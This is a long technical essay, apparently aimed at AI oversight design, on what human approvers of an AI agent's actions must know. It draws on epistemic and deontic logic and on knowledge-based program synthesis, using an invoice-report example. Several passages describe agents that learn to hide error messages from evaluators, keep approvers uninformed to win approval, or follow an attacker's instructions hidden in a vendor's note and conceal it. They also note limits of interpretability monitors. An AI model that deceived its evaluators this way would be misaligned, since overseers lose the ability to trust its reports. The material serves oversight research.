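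Giving the approver only some of the agent's knowledge can make the agent ask less often. In a variant of the game with system versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a user who sees only the first digit does best with an agent that always asks, for an average payoff of 1. If the user sees the full version number, the best average rises to 4/3, but to achieve it the agent must run one type of code without asking. Adding one more message that the agent can send can also turn an agent that always asks into one that almost never does. An organisation that improves its approval screens should therefore also prevent the agent from acting without approval, instead of assuming that it will ask. The results assume that asking doesn't lower the payoff and that the game has a single step. They also don't apply to an agent that is following an attacker's instructions, since it no longer shares the user's goals.

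*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies agents that learn from the judgments of people who see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent installs software and a human evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the evaluator doesn't suspect this strongly enough, a failed installation with a clean log looks better than one with visible errors, so the agent learns to hide errors.

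In another example, the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, so the agent learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation (making results look better than they are) and the second overjustification (sacrificing real performance to avoid being underrated). They prove that when events fully determine what the evaluator sees, a policy that is best according to the feedback but not in reality must show at least one of these failures relative to a policy that is best in reality but not according to the feedback.

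Approvals can also serve as training feedback. If a company rewards its agent whenever a user clicks "approve", and users see less than the agent does, the agent may learn to keep them uninformed. Violations of the relative rule would then lead to more violations.

Correcting for what evaluators can't see helps only sometimes. Training with an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three of four small simulations, and ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log with or without hidden error messages, so the two cases couldn't be told apart from the feedback. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the agent about what they can't see, which raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again.

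### Reading a model's knowledge in late 2026

By late 2026, laboratories could extract some of this information from a model's activations. Anthropic has developed techniques that describe its models' inner workings in plain language, which makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. These techniques don't provide a complete understanding of a model, and some researchers no longer aim for one. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned instead to safety work that it can test on today's models. ARC still pursues the more ambitious goal. *Returning to ARC* describes its plan to find mechanistic explanations of networks' behaviour and use them to detect misalignment.

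One of the new tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic has trained to turn the activations of its Claude models into readable text. One component describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from that description. A good reconstruction is evidence that the description carries the activation's information, but it doesn't prove that a human reader would understand the description correctly. Anthropic has also found an internal "workspace" in Claude that holds content absent from the model's output, which an approver who reads only the output would miss.

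Another tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about a second model's activations. An approver could ask one whether the agent had detected anything unusual about the totals. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can make an oracle worse at this. Oracles trained on activations from models that had been trained on a word-guessing game, in which the model has a secret word, could develop blind spots for particular concepts instead of getting better at reading them.

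Blind spots in a tool matter more for the relative rule than for a search for evidence. If the tool correctly reports that the agent copied raw rows because of an instruction in a vendor's note, the approver learns something important and can refuse. But the agent may still know about the supplier with one invoice even if the tool reports nothing unusual. Current tools can add facts to a fixed list, but they can't show that the approver knows everything relevant that the agent knows.

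## Duties to know and duties to inform

The formulas so far describe systems in which every approver complies, but in practice an approver may break the rule. The fault might lie with the approver, who should have found out what report.csv contained, or with someone who should have told them. We need a logic of obligation as well as a logic of knowledge to distinguish these cases.

Standard deontic logic compares the actual world with ideal worlds, in which everyone meets every obligation. A statement $\varphi$ ought to be true, written $\mathit{OB}\,\varphi$, if it is true in all the ideal worlds. There is always at least one ideal world, so $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$ can't both be obligatory. If $\varphi$ logically implies $\psi$, then $\mathit{OB}\,\varphi$ implies $\mathit{OB}\,\psi$, because $\psi$ is true in every ideal world where $\varphi$ is.

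### Åqvist's paradox

In 1967, the philosopher Lennart Åqvist found that carrying obligation across implication in this way causes trouble when the obligation is to know something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* illustrates the problem with Jones, a guard who ought to know that someone is robbing his bank. The same steps apply to an approver whose job is to know what report.csv contains:

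1. The file holds raw invoice rows ($\neg T$).
2. The approver ought to know this ($\mathit{OB}\,K_h\neg T$).
3. Whatever someone knows is true, so $K_h\neg T$ logically implies $\neg T$.
4. Therefore $\mathit{OB}\,K_h\neg T$ implies $\mathit{OB}\,\neg T$.
5. So the file ought to hold raw rows.

The conclusion is absurd, and it contradicts the user's restriction, under which the file ought to hold totals. Li points out in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics* that the situation is consistent: something bad is happening, it ought not to be happening, and someone ought to know about it. But standard deontic logic makes these three statements contradictory.

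The same principle causes no problem in version 1 of the knowledge requirement. "The approver ought to approve only files they know to hold totals" implies "the approver ought to approve only files that hold totals", which is the plain safety rule. The paradox arises only when someone has a duty to know about something that ought not to be the case.

### Four repairs

Hulstijn's *Need to Know* replaces the duty to know *that* something is so with a duty to know the answer to a question. For the invoice file, this gives $\mathit{OB}(K_hT\lor K_h\neg T)$, which resembles version 2. This duty implies only the trivial claim that the file ought either to hold totals or not to, so the paradox no longer follows.

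But this repair has an odd consequence once we add the user's restriction. In every ideal world, the file holds totals and the approver knows whether it does, so the approver knows that it holds totals. The approver therefore ought to know that the file holds totals, even when it actually holds raw rows and so nobody could know that. According to *Reasoning about Epistemic Rights* (Li 2025), the duty should depend on the facts, so if the approver ought to know whether the file holds totals, and it doesn't, then the approver ought to know that it doesn't. Adding this principle to standard deontic logic brings Åqvist's paradox back.

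A second repair changes what "ought" applies to. Li wants a logic in which nobody has a duty to know a falsehood, but simply adding that rule fails. Applied to the statement "the approver knows $\neg T$", the rule means that if the approver ought to know that they know $\neg T$, then they do know $\neg T$. Most logics of knowledge treat knowing something and knowing that one knows it as equivalent, so anyone with a duty to know something would already know it, and nobody could neglect such a duty.

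Li's solution follows Hilpinen's *On the Sick Father, the Repentant Sinner, and Other Problems* (2019), which separates the truth of what someone knows from that person's belief in it. "The approver ought to know that the file holds raw rows" then means that the file does hold raw rows and that the approver ought to believe it. Only the belief is obligatory, so the paradox disappears. However, the ideal world in Li's model of the bank is strange, because it contains no robbery but the guard still believes that there is one. Li's version also treats any true belief as knowledge, so an approver could fulfil the duty with a lucky guess.

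A third option is a conditional obligation, which concerns the best worlds where some condition holds. "Given that the file holds raw rows, the approver ought to know it" implies only that the file holds raw rows in the best worlds where it holds raw rows. This is compatible with a general duty that it hold totals. But the paradox returns if the duty becomes unconditional whenever the file holds raw rows. *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) lets a duty become unconditional only if the person knows that the condition holds. That works for a duty to refuse the file, but a duty to know what the file holds would become unconditional only after the approver already knew.

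The fourth repair applies obligations to actions, such as opening the file. A duty to open the file implies nothing about what it ought to contain, and an inspector can easily check whether the approver opened it. But the approver might open it and learn nothing. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) uses a form of obligation that specifies both an action and a result that holds after it, so the duty could be to open the file and thereby learn whether it contains totals.

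An approval rule doesn't need most of this machinery, because it requires knowledge only if the approver approves. Version 2 and the user's restriction together imply that the approver ought to approve only if they know that the file holds totals. An approver with a file of raw rows can comply by refusing it. The paradox becomes a problem when an investigator wants to say that the approver ought to have known what was in the file.

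### When knowledge creates the duty

*The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, by Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, gives examples in which a person acquires a duty by learning something. An approval rule differs because the duty it imposes requires knowledge.

Their main example is Uma, a doctor whose neighbour Sam is ill. She has no duty to treat him until his daughter Ann tells her about the illness. To model this, Pacuit and colleagues give every run, which they call a history, a value. Only the ranking of the values matters:

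| | Uma treats Sam | Uma doesn't treat Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam is well | 1 (she embarrasses herself) | 2 |

An action is good at a given moment if every best continuation from that moment includes it. A person has a duty to perform an action if only they can perform it and they know it is good. Before Ann speaks, Uma doesn't know that treating Sam is good, because she can't rule out that he is well, in which case treatment would be worse than doing nothing. Ann's message rules out the histories in which Sam is well, so Uma acquires the duty to treat him. The message can rule out those histories because the model contains none in which Ann lies.

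Suppose an approver sees only a file's name, report.csv. Let sending totals be worth 10, refusing 6, and sending raw rows 0. Approving is best if the file holds totals, and refusing is best if it holds raw rows, so the approver doesn't know which action is best and has no duty to do either.

Pacuit and colleagues also define a weaker "default" duty, which depends only on the most plausible histories. If hidden instructions are rare enough for the approver to disregard, the approver has a default duty to approve, even when the file actually holds raw rows.

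Grossi and colleagues model how announcements change duties. In their logic, a person ought to do whatever happens in the best situations that he or she can't rule out. An uninformed approver can't rule out that the file holds totals and that approving it will turn out well, so the approver ought to approve. If someone truthfully announces that the file holds raw rows, the approver can rule that situation out and ought to refuse. An all-things-considered obligation is their term for what a person ought to do in light of all the relevant facts. In the run where the file holds raw rows, the approver already had an all-things-considered obligation to refuse before the announcement.

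They also adapt an example from the philosopher John Horty's work on epistemic oughts. Fumio and Chiyo must bet correctly on a coin hidden under a cup. Chiyo looks at the coin and secretly makes sure it shows heads, and so ought to bet on heads. Fumio could place the same bet but doesn't know it is the right one, so he has no duty to place it.

In Cignarale's logic, a person ought instead to choose the action with the highest average value across the situations they consider possible, counting each as equally likely. For the uninformed approver, approving has an average value of 5 and refusing always has a value of 6, so the approver ought to refuse.

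| Account | When a person has a duty to act | What the uninformed approver should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pacuit and colleagues, full duty | The action is best in every possible history | No duty either way |
| Pacuit and colleagues, default duty | The action is best in every plausible history | Approve |
| Grossi and colleagues | The action occurs in all the best possible situations | Approve |
| Cignarale | The action has the highest average value | Refuse |

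The last answer depends on the numbers. If refusing were worth 4, the approver should approve. The approval rule requires an uninformed approver to refuse whatever the stakes, so none of these accounts guarantees compliance with it.

### Ignorance as a way out

If duties arise only from knowledge, people can avoid them by not finding out. Uma seems to have no duty to treat Sam before she hears that he is ill, but the same reasoning excuses an approver who could open the file and chooses not to.

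Pacuit and colleagues' definition doesn't create a duty to look, either. Suppose checking the file takes 1 point off the value of the outcome. If the file holds totals, approving is worth 10 without checking and 9 after checking. If it holds raw rows, refusing is worth 6 without checking and 5 after checking. Checking isn't good in either run, although it is sensible for someone who doesn't know which run they are in. Removing the deduction wouldn't create a duty, because an equally good history without the check would still exist.

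Cignarale's averages do create such a duty. Checking first is worth $(9+5)/2=7$, more than approving or refusing blindly. (If the check deducted 3 points, refusing would be better.) A well-known puzzle in Cignarale's paper shows how this approach differs from Pacuit and colleagues' definition. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and rescuers can block only one shaft against a flood. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking neither is never best given where the miners actually are, so Pacuit and colleagues' definition can't make it a duty. Yet it is the right choice for rescuers who don't know where the miners are, since blocking a shaft at random saves only five on average.

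Another solution is to base the duty on something the approver always knows. Suppose the designer gives the lowest value to every run in which the approver approves without knowing what the file contains. Approvers in the formal model always recognise their own ignorance, so an uninformed approver choosing between approving and refusing knows that refusing is better and therefore has a duty to refuse. Real approvers may not recognise that they are uninformed, so the screen should indicate what information it omits.

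Institutions can also have duties that don't depend on what they know. Pacuit and colleagues describe Mary, who has a heart attack while a patient in a hospital. The hospital can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know, because it ought to have procedures that keep its staff informed about her condition. Pacuit and colleagues leave this kind of duty outside their formal model, but it closely resembles the duty of an organisation that asks people to approve an agent's actions.

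### The duty to inform

Uma can't act until someone tells her about Sam, so Ann has a duty to tell her. Ann knows that Sam, her father, is ill, that every best continuation includes his treatment, and that Uma will treat him only if she hears about the illness. This argument assumes that Ann tells the truth, that Uma believes her and that Uma does the right thing. Pacuit and colleagues justify these assumptions by supposing it is common knowledge that everyone's preferences match the shared values. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions doesn't have those preferences, and an approver who approves everything won't act on a warning.

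Cignarale derives a duty to inform from average values. Alice must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, but is useless for patients with a certain allergy. The second works 40 percent of the time for everyone. Alice thinks the patient is equally likely to have the allergy or not, so for her the first drug has an average value of 50 and the second 40, and she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy, which makes the first drug's value 0. If Bethany tells Alice, Alice ought to switch to the second drug, so Bethany ought to tell her.

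Alice also believes that Bethany doesn't know about the allergy, so she has no reason to ask her. A duty to answer questions would therefore not protect the patient. Li and Markovich (2025), in *A Dynamic Logic of the Right to Know*, distinguish several kinds of right to know, including "claims" and "powers". If a patient has a claim to a test result, the doctor must share it without being asked, while a patient with a power to know it can oblige the doctor to share it by asking. Approvers need a claim to material facts, for the same reason that courts gave for patients.

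Even when people ask, the wording of a question can cause problems. In Li and Markovich's logic, a question creates a duty to answer only if the asker has a right to the whole answer, which Li regards as a flaw. Suppose an approver has a right to know whether a file holds raw rows but not what one supplier charges. If the approver asks whether it is true both that the file holds raw rows and that the supplier charges over $10,000, the question creates no duty to reveal even whether the file holds raw rows.

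A duty to inform must also specify what the agent should leave out. *From Knowledge to Action* (Li, Aucher and colleagues, 2025) defines what a sender must and may announce by the states of knowledge the receiver should ideally be in. For example, if the approver shouldn't learn the invoice amounts, the agent must announce that it copied the rows without revealing what they contain. Li and Markovich use the same idea and require every ideal state of knowledge to be compatible with the actual facts. This avoids Åqvist's paradox because only the receiver's information has to be ideal, so the agent's duty to announce that the file holds raw rows doesn't imply that the file ought to hold them.

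### Failing to warn

Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, study when one party is to blame for not warning another. Their example is the 1969 killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in California by Prosenjit Poddar, who had told a psychiatrist at a university clinic that he intended to murder her. Her parents could have taken her away for a while, but they didn't know when the danger would be greatest. In their simplified model, Naumov and Tao assume the university knew that would be in October.

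In one definition, a group is blameable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the group knew how another group could have prevented it. Knowing how means that the second group had an action that would have prevented the outcome in every situation the first group couldn't rule out. A group can also be blameable for failing to use an action of its own.

Applied to an approver who sees only a file name and an agent that knows the contents, the definition gives different results for the two possible mistakes:

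| Mistake | Did the approver know how to prevent it? | Did the agent know how the approver could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The approver approves raw rows | Yes, by refusing | Yes, by refusing |
| The approver refuses totals | No | Yes, by approving |

An approver who sends the auditor raw rows can't use ignorance of the file's contents as an excuse, because refusing would have kept raw rows from the auditor whatever the file held. Ignorance is a good excuse for an approver who refuses to send totals, as it was for Tarasoff's parents, because approving would have delivered totals only if the file held them.

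The definition blames too many people for the first mistake. Everyone who understands the approval process knows that refusing a file stops it, even an agent that never opened the file. A duty to warn should apply only to those who know of the danger or ought to know. The California Supreme Court took this approach in 1976, in the suit Tarasoff's parents brought against the university. It ruled that therapists have a duty to protect an intended victim if they determine that a patient is dangerous, or if they should have done so by the standards of their profession.

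Naumov and Tao pool the knowledge of a group's members, so two programs can be jointly blameable even if neither knew enough alone. Like the relative rule, pooling stops a designer from evading responsibility by splitting a task between agents. But when responsibility is shared, nobody may act. Pacuit and colleagues discuss the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. They quote an account, since disputed, that at least 38 people saw or heard part of the attack. In their analysis, the neighbours knew that someone should call the police, but no particular neighbour had to, so none had even a default duty to call. If an agent, a monitor and two approvers could all report the raw rows, the rule should name one of them to do it.

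### Who owes what in the invoice case

| Party | Duty | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| User | Tell the agent and the approver about the restriction and any unusual concerns | When the user assigns the task |
| Agent | Report the material facts it knows, without waiting for a question | When it learns them |
| Organisation running the system | Get every listed fact to the approver, including those the agent doesn't know or conceals | Before it asks anyone to approve |
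| Approver | Read the report, and refuse unless it settles the listed facts | When the request arrives |

The agent's duty is an instruction to software, and an attacker who can make the agent copy raw rows may also make it hide that it did so. The organisation must therefore provide a second source, such as a trusted monitor. If the organisation shows the approver only a file name and the approver sends the raw rows, both are at fault, the approver for not refusing and the organisation for not supplying the information. If the screen clearly describes the file, the organisation has met its duty to inform, and an approver who doesn't read the description before approving has failed in the duty to know.

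## From the requirement to a working approval procedure

The formulas and duties so far specify what an approver must know, but not what anyone should do at each step. A knowledge-based program comes closer, because it attaches an action to each state of knowledge. Two short programs cover the invoice case. The approver's program applies whenever a request is open:

- If you know that the file holds only totals ($K_hT$), approve.
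- If you know that it doesn't ($K_h\neg T$), reject.
- Otherwise, ask what the file holds.

The agent's program gets the necessary information to the approver. It uses the list $M$ of material facts:

- For each fact in $M$, report whether it is true until you know that the approver knows the answer.
- When you know this for every fact in $M$, request approval.

The agent keeps reporting on $\varphi$ as long as $\neg K_a(K_h\varphi\lor K_h\neg\varphi)$. If the agent might obey hidden instructions, a trusted monitor can follow this program instead.

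The second program adapts one that Halpern uses to spread a value through a network. Each computer that knows the value sends it to every neighbour, except those that it knows already have it. Neither program mentions receipts or retries. Those details belong to the implementation, and they vary with the conditions:

| Conditions | An ordinary procedure that implements the agent's program |
|---|---|
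| Every report arrives within one step | Send each report once, wait one step, then request approval |
| Reports can get lost, but not every time | Resend each report until a confirmation arrives |
| The approver's screen already shows the facts | Request approval immediately |

The second procedure works only if the approver never confirms a report before receiving it. Knapp and colleagues analyse the same arrangement for a sender that transmits one bit over an unreliable channel. A bit could conceivably be confirmed without being delivered, but this never happens in their program, so the sender can infer from a confirmation that the receiver knows the bit. If a mail server instead confirmed reports that were still in a queue and might never reach the approver, the agent could infer nothing from a confirmation about what the approver knows, and would have to keep reporting.

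### Resolving the circularity

The programs seem to go round in a circle. What the parties do depends on what they know, what they know depends on which runs are possible, and which runs are possible depends on what they do. The standard solution, which Halpern summarises, is to guess a system and check whether the guess confirms itself:

1. Guess a system $R$.
2. Use $R$ to work out which tests for knowledge succeed in each local state. This turns the knowledge-based program $\mathsf{Pg}$ into an ordinary procedure, $\mathsf{Pg}^{R}$, which prescribes an action for each local state.
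3. Find all the runs that this procedure can produce in the given context $\gamma$. The context specifies the possible starting situations, how the surroundings behave, what each action does and which complete histories are admissible.
4. Compare the result with $R$. If they are the same, $\mathsf{Pg}^{R}$ is an implementation.

In symbols, the guess is right if

$$R=\mathbf{R}(\mathsf{Pg}^{R},\gamma).$$

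Mathematicians call such an $R$ a fixed point, because putting it through steps 2 and 3 gives it back unchanged.

Suppose the file may hold totals or raw rows, the screen at first shows only the file name, and any answer to the approver's question is accurate. A first guess is that the approver approves every request at once. In that system, the approver can't tell from the file name alone whether $T$ is true, so the program prescribes asking, and the guess fails. A second guess is that the approver asks first, then approves if the answer is "totals" and rejects if it is "raw rows". The tests prescribe exactly this behaviour, so it is an implementation.

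### A program that nobody can implement

Some programs have no fixed point. Suppose a designer wants a monitor to avoid duplicate alarms and gives it the rule "warn exactly when you know that no warning will ever be given." If the monitor never warns in any run, it always knows that no warning will be given, so the rule requires it to warn. If it warns in some run, it must know at that moment that no warning will ever be given, which is impossible because known facts are true and it is giving a warning.

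The monitor's rule has the same form as an example in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), in which a party should set a bit to 1 if it knows that the bit will never be 1. The book describes this as a specification that no system can satisfy. The designer can fix the monitor's rule by making it about the past: "warn if you know that there is a problem and that nobody has warned yet."

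### Programs with several implementations

Suppose two reviewers look at the same request at the same time, and each has the instruction "approve if you know that the other will approve, and otherwise refuse." If both approve in every run, each knows that the other will approve, so both comply. If neither ever approves, neither can know that the other will, so refusing also complies. The instruction therefore doesn't determine whether they should approve or refuse.

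A more informative screen makes this worse. Suppose the screen shows both reviewers whether the file holds totals or raw rows. In each case they can both approve or both refuse, which gives four implementations. In one of them, they approve only raw rows. The instruction permits this because it refers to the other reviewer's decision and not to the file.

A program can also have several implementations even if it doesn't refer to anyone's future actions. Fagin and colleagues describe a robot on a track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. It starts at 0, and its surroundings move it forward at unpredictable times, by at most one position per step. A sensor gives its position with an error of at most 1. The robot can use only the current sensor reading, and its program is "halt if you know that you are at position 2, 3 or 4."

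One implementation halts only when the reading is 3, which guarantees that the position is 2, 3 or 4. A reading of 4 isn't enough, because the robot may have passed through the region without getting a reading of 3 and now be at position 5. Another implementation halts at readings of 3, 4 or 5. This robot can't get past position 4, because every possible reading there makes it halt. A reading of 4 therefore means position 3 or 4, and a reading of 5 means position 4, so in both cases the robot knows it is in the region.

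Both procedures implement the program and stop the robot only in the right region, but the first sometimes lets it cross that region without ever stopping, while the second always stops it. Under the second procedure, the robot knows more from the same readings because it would have stopped before reaching the later positions.

The same thing can happen with approvals. Suppose report.csv certainly holds totals when the request appears, and approving the request sends the file at once. If the request stays open, the agent may later overwrite the file with raw rows without changing the screen. The approver has no clock and must approve if they know $T$ and wait otherwise. An approver who always approves immediately never sees the screen after an overwrite, and so knows $T$. An approver who always waits is right to do so, because they might be looking at the screen after an overwrite and therefore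 don't know $T$. Two organisations could both follow this rule perfectly, yet one would send every file and the other would send none.

Fagin and colleagues don't regard multiple implementations as a fault in themselves, since a specification often leaves choices open. The designer of an approval procedure should either check that every implementation is acceptable or write a program that has only one.

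### When there is exactly one implementation

Fagin and colleagues prove that a program has exactly one implementation under three conditions, where "one" means that all its implementations produce the same set of runs:

- **No tests about the future:** every test for knowledge concerns how things are now.
- **Witnesses:** whenever a party doesn't know a fact, a situation that it can't rule out and in which the fact is false occurs no later than the present time in some run.
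- **No dead ends:** any history that the parties can produce step by step can continue as a complete run that the context admits.

A shared clock guarantees the second condition. If every party can tell the time from its local state, all the situations that party can't rule out occur at the present time.

The proof builds the system one step at a time. The context gives the possible starting situations, which determine what everyone knows at time 0 and therefore what they do next. Their actions determine the possible situations at time 1, and so on. Each test depends only on situations already constructed, so the construction never involves a choice. In the overwriting example without a clock, the situation that prevents the approver from knowing $T$ lies in the future and exists only if the approver waits. With a clock, the approver knows at the first moment that no overwrite has happened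 yet, and has to approve.

| Program | Does it test the future? | Can the parties tell the time? | Number of implementations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn if no warning will ever be given | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Approve if the other reviewer will, with a screen that always looks the same | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Halt if you are in the region | No | No | 2 |
| Halt if you are in the region | No | Yes | 1 |
| The approver's program for the invoice case | No | Yes | 1 |
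| The agent's program for the invoice case | No | Yes | 1 |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Knapp and colleagues note that the program for sending one bit has a single implementation even though its parties can't tell the time.

Version 3 of the knowledge requirement concerns the future, namely what sending the file could lead to, so the theorem doesn't cover a program that tests for it. A designer can often replace such a test with one about the present. For example, "Could an outside contractor receive the amounts?" might become "Does the file hold raw rows, and does the auditor's address forward to a contractor?" This works if the present facts determine what could happen after sending, but not if the outcome depends on a later decision that itself depends on what someone knows.

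### Moving a procedure to a new setting

An organisation may test an approval program in one setting and then introduce it in another. The computer scientist Beverly Sanders pointed out that a property of a knowledge-based program can hold in one setting and fail even in a narrower one, where fewer things can happen. In reply, Halpern examines the program described earlier, which keeps increasing $y$ by 1 as long as it knows that $x=0$, in three contexts where $y$ starts at 0 and $x$ never changes. The last column gives the corresponding situation for the approver's program.

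| What the program can read | Possible values of $x$ | What happens to $y$ | Corresponding approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | Any | Rises if $x=0$, otherwise stays at 0 | Sees what the file holds, and approves only totals |
| $y$ only | Any | Stays at 0 | Sees only the file name, and asks every time |
| $y$ only | 0 only | Rises forever | Sees only the file name, but the file always holds totals, and approves at once |

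The third context is the second with some starting situations removed, yet "$y$ never equals 1" is true in the second and false in the third. An ordinary program can't lose such a property this way, because removing starting situations only removes some of its runs. With a knowledge-based program, removing them can also add new runs, because the parties know more and therefore act differently.

Halpern replies that the objection depends on what it means for a program to satisfy a property "given" a starting condition. This could mean that the property holds for every set of starting situations that meet the condition. Narrowing the condition then can't break the property, since the definition already covers every narrower set. Sanders considered only the largest set of starting situations that meet the condition, and under that definition narrowing the condition can break the property. The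 two definitions agree for ordinary programs with run-based properties, but not for knowledge-based programs.

He also argues that a designer shouldn't want to keep the properties lost this way. In his example, three computers stand in a line, and the first has a value to pass to the second, which normally forwards it to the third. If the third is certain to start with the same value, and all three computers know this, the second doesn't need to send anything. The property "the second computer eventually sends the third a message" then fails, but all three computers still end up with the right value.

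For approvals, this argument is only partly reassuring. Suppose a company tests the approver's program with an unreliable agent and a screen that shows only file names. The approver always asks what the file holds, and the company's auditors come to rely on the record of answers. The company then switches to an agent that reliably writes only totals. The approver now knows $T$ without asking, so the program prescribes immediate approval. The approvals are still correct, but they no longer produce the record the auditors need. If the company wants that record, it must require it explicitly.

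Extra information can also stop people from learning from each other. Halpern illustrates this with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose two children are both muddy, and their father tells them that at least one of them is. He then repeatedly asks whether they know that they are muddy. At first both answer "No". Each then realises that the other must have seen a muddy forehead, so both answer "Yes" the next time. If the father had instead told them that the first child was muddy, that child would have answered "Yes" whether or not the second was muddy, and the second would have learned nothing from the answer. Similarly, a second approver who learns from a colleague's questions loses that source of information if someone briefs the colleague in advance.

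When the setting changes, the designer can either keep the existing ordinary procedure or work out a new implementation of the same knowledge-based program. If the new setting is strictly narrower, the existing procedure keeps all its run-based properties, although it may now ask unnecessary questions. If the new setting is wider, keeping the procedure can be dangerous. For example, an approver who rightly approved every file from a reliable agent will also approve any raw rows from an unreliable replacement. A new implementation still never approves raw rows, because approval requires knowing $T$, but it may approve nothing if nobody answers the approver's questions. Most real changes widen some possibilities and narrow others, so the designer should usually work out a new implementation.

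### What software can work out

Epistemic model checkers are programs that can test a proposed implementation. A designer supplies a finite model and a formula, which can include claims about what someone knows, and the program determines whether the formula holds in the model. For example, it could check whether the approver knows $T$ exactly when the screen shows "rows summed". If the formula fails, the program can produce a counterexample.

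The answer depends on what the parties remember. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) considers parties that remember everything, parties that use only their current observation, and parties that know their current observation and the time. It reports that the model checker MCK supports all three, while MCMAS, Verics and MCTK support only parties that use just their current observation. Adding the time suits an approver who forgets earlier messages but has a clock on the screen, and it also meets the witness condition for a unique implementation.

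Huang and van der Meyden extended MCK to find the implementation automatically. The designer writes a program containing tests such as $K_hT$, and the software replaces each test with an equivalent condition on what the party can observe. It represents large sets of states with compact diagrams instead of listing them one by one, because even twenty independent yes-or-no facts give $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations. They tried the method on the muddy children puzzle and on a program that a ring of computers uses to elect a leader.

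The method requires tests that don't refer to the future and parties that can tell the time, so each program has only one implementation. It also excludes loops, because some programs with loops need unlimited memory if the parties remember everything. To use it for the agent's program above, a designer would have to replace the loop "report until you know" with a fixed number of attempts and decide what happens if they all fail.

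Van der Meyden and Vardi solve a more general problem. Their algorithm takes a finite model of the surroundings and a specification that may include conditions on both knowledge and the future. It decides whether any procedure for a single party satisfies the specification, and constructs one if so. The algorithm uses an infinite tree in which each node represents a sequence of observations and is labelled with what the party knows after them and what it does next. It checks whether a consistent labelling exists, and can extract a procedure with finite memory from it.

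For a model of size $|E|$ and a formula of length $|\psi|$, the running time is at most

$$2^{O(|E|)}\cdot 2^{2^{O(|\psi|)}}.$$

The second factor is doubly exponential, so lengthening the formula by a fixed amount can square the worst-case bound. No algorithm can do much better, because the problem is already this hard even when the specification doesn't mention knowledge and the parties can observe everything. Mentioning knowledge therefore doesn't raise the worst-case complexity. But the first factor is exponential in the size of the model, which is very large if it has a separate state for every combination of twenty facts.

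No algorithm solves the general problem for two parties. Van der Meyden and Vardi derive this from a result by Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner about two parties with incomplete information. A designer can avoid this limitation by constructing only the approver's procedure and describing everything the agent might do, including misbehaviour, as part of the environment.

Some cases with more than one party are also solvable, such as when the agent observes at least as much as the approver and the specification uses knowledge only "positively". Version 2 meets the second condition because it requires knowledge before an approval. A rule that requires approval *whenever* the approver knows $T$ doesn't, because it uses knowledge as a trigger.

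Knapp and colleagues address programs that may have no implementation or several. In one of their examples, a variable $x$ starts at 0 and the program can't read it. The program may set $x$ to 3 if it knows that $x$ is not 1, and may set it to 1 if it knows that $x$ is not 3. This program has two consistent interpretations, one in which $x$ can become 1 but never 3, and one in which it can become 3 but never 1. The obvious way to find such a fixed point is to start with a guess and keep correcting it, but the guesses can alternate forever. If $x$ never changes, both tests succeed, so both changes are possible. If both changes are possible, both tests fail, so $x$ never changes.

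The method keeps two sets of situations, those that must be reachable and those that might be. It counts a test for knowledge as successful only if the fact holds in every situation that might be reachable, and as failed only if the fact is false in a situation that must be reachable. Each round can only add situations to the first set or remove them from the second, so the process can't cycle.

Suppose the program may also set $x$ to 1 unconditionally, and the second test now allows it to set $x$ to 2 instead of 1. The value 1 must then be reachable, so the first test fails and 3 is unreachable. The second test therefore succeeds, and 2 is reachable. The two sets end up equal, so there is exactly one interpretation. For the original program, the sets never become equal. When that happens, the designer needs to look at the program more closely, but can't tell from the result whether it has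 no interpretation, several, or just one that the method can't find. Knapp and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called TEMIC and proved that the sets always end up equal if the parties can tell the time.

Other tools rely on proofs. Bickford, Constable and colleagues (2011), in *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures*, use the proof assistant Nuprl, in which a proof that a specification can be satisfied yields a program that satisfies it. Their example is a sender that transmits a sequence of bits, repeating each one until it knows that the receiver knows it, much like the agent's program above. The method doesn't need a shared clock, but a person must guide some of the proofs. Belardinelli and colleagues' automatic checking method, mentioned earlier, allows variables such as whole numbers, which could represent invoice amounts. They used it to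 verify a protocol that lets a group of diners find out whether one of them paid for dinner without revealing who.

All these tools work with implicit knowledge, so they may find a procedure that no approver would think of. Suppose that copying rows always takes the agent one step and summing them always takes two. The request's arrival time then reveals what report.csv holds, even if the screen shows only the file name. The software could correctly replace "if you know that the file holds totals" with "if the request arrived at step 3". An approver who looked at the clock would count as knowing what the file holds, even if they had never heard of the difference in timing.

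## Reports from which an approver can actually learn the facts

The approver who counts as knowing what report.csv holds just from looking at the clock is an example of a problem that logicians call logical omniscience. As Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, the standard definition implies that a party knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows:

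$$(K_h\varphi\land K_h(\varphi\Rightarrow\psi))\Rightarrow K_h\psi.$$

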